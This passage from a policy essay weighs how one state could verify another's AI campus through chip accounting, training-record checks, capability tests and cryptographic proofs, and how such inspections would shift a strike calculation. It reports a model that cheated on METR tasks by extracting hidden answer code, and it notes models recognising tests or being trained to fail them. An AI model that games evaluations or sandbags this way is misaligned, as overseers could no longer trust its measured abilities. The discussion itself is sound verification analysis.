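Suppose B has falsified 10% of the intervals. Checking 20 intervals at random would catch at least one false one 88% of the time (1 − 0.9²⁰), and checking 44 would do so 99% of the time. Accurate records of one training run do not rule out another, so B's declared work must also add up to what its chips could have done. If 100,000 chips ran for three months and the records account for the work of 60,000, the other 40,000 could have trained a model that B did not declare.

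*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists this kind of re-running as one of six largely independent ways to verify how a state uses thousands of AI chips. The others include security features built into the chips, which could log their activity, and devices that intercept the data passing between them. The remaining three are whistleblowers, interviews and ordinary spying. The methods that rely on people are available now, though nobody knows how well they would work. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get round the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. For instance, someone still has to build the trusted computers and find a way to spot data and code designed to fool the re-run. Built-in security features also require A to trust the chips' manufacturer, and B might have to replace chips that lack them.

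Cryptographers are working on ways to prove that a training run followed its declared steps without revealing anything else about it. *Training Witnesses* (2026) says some existing methods work only on tiny models, and proposes instead recording a compressed fingerprint of the weights at every update. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes hashing and timestamping all data entering and leaving a site, so that the operator could later show that its declared work matched the record. Neither method would help A unless B had installed it before the dispute began.

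### Why capability is harder to measure than computing power

Counting the chips in a data centre puts an upper limit on its computing power, because a chip cannot do more calculations than its design allows. Testing a model puts only a lower limit on its abilities. A model that fails at a problem may still be able to solve it, since the testers may have given it poor instructions or too little time, or it may have been trained to fail.

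Even a cooperative developer and an expert evaluator may be unable to settle on a figure. In June METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's newest model, on software tasks to estimate its 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. The model often cheated. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depended on how METR treated these attempts:

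| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | About 11 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours |

The uncertainty range for the middle figure was 13 to 11,400 hours, and the upper end is more than five years of full-time work. METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement.

METR had far better access than A could expect. OpenAI supplied the final model, a "railfree" version of it, the model's raw reasoning and written answers to questions. METR concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, but it based this partly on test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI progress. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) likewise put the model below the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. In a dispute over B's campus, the equivalent evidence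 would come from B, the accused party.

B would also have a reason to make its model look weak, whereas companies usually want theirs to look strong. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) thinks it is currently infeasible to set an upper limit on what an AI system can do. Models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, and researchers cannot reliably predict a model's abilities from the computing power and data used to train it. He would treat a test result as a reason to investigate further, never as definitive evidence.

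### Research by AI and control of the project

Rendall and colleagues think the suspicion most likely to provoke a strike is that B's systems are improving themselves at an explosive rate. Power meters are a poor guide to this because research can need very little computing power. Scher cites a study of the algorithmic advances behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two large models released in 2024. It found that developers had worked out about half of these advances with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a project trying to reach the frontier will eventually need a big cluster, where inspectors could look for unfamiliar training methods.

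Inspectors at a known laboratory could interview researchers and read experiment records. They could also use software to screen the code and the requests that staff send to the models. AI companies already screen requests for forbidden uses. Scher thinks they could easily add AI research to the list, but would find it very hard to prove to outsiders that the screening covered everything. For secret projects, he trusts spying and whistleblowers most. He suggests copying the American financial regulator, which gives informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

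Scher has in mind a treaty that bans such research. Without one, A would struggle to interpret what it found. The leading AI companies are all trying to automate their own research, so discovering that B's laboratory does it too would barely change *p*. A would need to know how much automation had sped up the research, and even the laboratory's own staff might not be sure.

Inspectors could use contracts, interviews and the list of people with access to the weights to establish who formally controls the campus. Baker and colleagues do not claim that their technical methods would reveal who owns a company, though whistleblowers might reveal it. Findings about control could also go out of date quickly. Patell and Guest observe that a government might buy powerful capabilities from a company that remains independent, or later become much more closely involved with it.

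### Proving restraint without giving away the model

An innocent developer in B has good reason to keep inspectors away from its weights, since anyone who copied them would have the model. It could instead let the inspectors test the model remotely by sending questions and receiving answers, as METR did, but they could not then be sure they were testing B's best model.

A stricter arrangement would use a small computer that both sides had examined and guarded. B would load its model, the computer would check that the model's hash matched the one B had declared, and only the results of agreed tests would leave the room. No such facility is ready for use between rival governments.

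A zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it, might eventually replace the room. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes proofs that an answer came from a particular model and that a model reaches a stated score on questions an auditor has chosen. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) finds that proofs about training are substantially harder. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* adds that a "hollow" model can pass proofs that it has answered a question with little computation. The larger gap for A is that B could prove everything about a weak model while hiding a strong one.

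B's government could instead try to show that it would not use a decisive system to threaten A's survival. Patell and Guest examine how the United States might do this, and much of their analysis would apply to any leading AI power. Simply spending money on reassurance would not work, because an aggressive state would spend as much to gain time. Promises that would damage a state's reputation if broken are a little better, but a state with overwhelming power may stop caring what others think of it.

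For the near future they suggest a package of modest steps:

- sustained diplomacy
- leaders with a record of restraint
- stronger legislative control over first strikes and covert action
- a rule in the documents that govern AI models' behaviour that they must respect other countries' sovereignty

More speculatively, a state could place many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely. If it then attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy them. Patell and Guest also consider weapons that could fire only in response to aggression. The strongest guarantee would be AI systems that could not, or would not, help to subdue another country. To trust this guarantee, a rival would have to know that the systems had this limit, that their successors would keep it and that no secret system lacked it. Developers cannot yet make models refuse requests reliably, and someone who has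 a model's weights can cheaply remove its refusals.

Weaker measures could still keep A below its 60% threshold. Even if A were certain that B was about to finish a decisive system, a measure that lowered the chance of B using it against A from 70% to 55% would be enough.

### The case against inspections

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that agreements on AI are almost impossible to verify against a hostile government. The same model can write a legal brief in the morning and draft a fraudulent email at noon, with "no inspectable change in inventory". They expect China to cheat while American courts hold American companies to the rules. They also point to the Treaty of Versailles, which Germany violated between the world wars without serious consequences. (They disclose that the AI model Claude largely wrote the section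 that contains the argument about verification, which is no reason to dismiss it.)

Dodge and Hochberg are right that a visit cannot show how B will use a model. They go too far in saying that computing time cannot be inspected, since a meter can at least record how much power a site uses, and the experiments with sensors suggest that such measurements may reveal more. Their alternative is for the United States and its allies, which control the main sources of chips and chipmaking tools, to deny both to China. Koopmanschap and Barten think that the same concentration of suppliers would let governments track every new chip. Dodge and Hochberg answer this in part with cases of smuggling, which would weaken a register as well as an export ban. Their example from Versailles supports them less, because by their own account other governments knew about the German violations and lacked the will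 to act, so better inspections would not have solved the problem.

Another objection is that inspectors might steal secrets. AI Frontiers warns that observing a rival closely enough to follow its progress could also help a state catch up. Defenders of inspection reply that inspectors need not see the secrets, because software or a guarded computer could report only whether B had complied. But the sensors may also leak secrets. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* cites research in which observers worked out a model's design from a chip's magnetic emissions. A slow meter on the building's main supply would probably reveal much less than a fast probe on each chip, so B might accept the meter but refuse the probe.

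Inspections could also help A choose targets. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that knowing where the computing clusters are could inform enforcement. A can already see the buildings by satellite, but a visit might reveal which hall matters most or where a saboteur could get in. If that raised *q* from 0.5 to 0.75, A's strike threshold would fall from 60% to 40%. An innocent B could reasonably refuse inspections for this reason alone. It might accept inspectors from a third country who gave A only the answers to questions agreed beforehand.

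### What A could settle now

With today's methods, inspectors who could enter every hall could determine whether the campus holds anywhere near as many advanced chips as A believes. They could often tell from logs, interviews and the network layout whether it was a frontier training site, provided B had little time to prepare. They could not establish that the system was close to decisive, that B had no second site or copy of the model, or that B would never use it against A.

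An inspection is therefore better at showing that a campus is harmless than at justifying an attack on a dangerous one. A reached its original estimate of 20% for *p* by multiplying an 80% chance that the campus houses B's frontier project by two further probabilities of 50% each. This example leaves out what A has already learned from B's consent, and assumes that a surprise visit would find a frontier project 90% of the time if there was one and wrongly report one 5% of the time if there wasn't. If the inspectors found nothing, the 80% would drop to 30% and *p* to about 7%. If they reported a frontier project, *p* would rise only to 25%.

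With weeks of notice, B could pause the training run and fill the halls with customers' work. If that cut the inspectors' chance of finding the project to 50%, a visit that found nothing would lower *p* only to 17%. A should therefore bargain harder for short notice and a meter left on the supply cable after the visit than for a longer tour. Neither measure would give A grounds for bombing. Even if A were certain it had found B's frontier project, it would need to be about 77% sure of each of the other two claims to reach its threshold, and inspectors cannot reliably test those claims.
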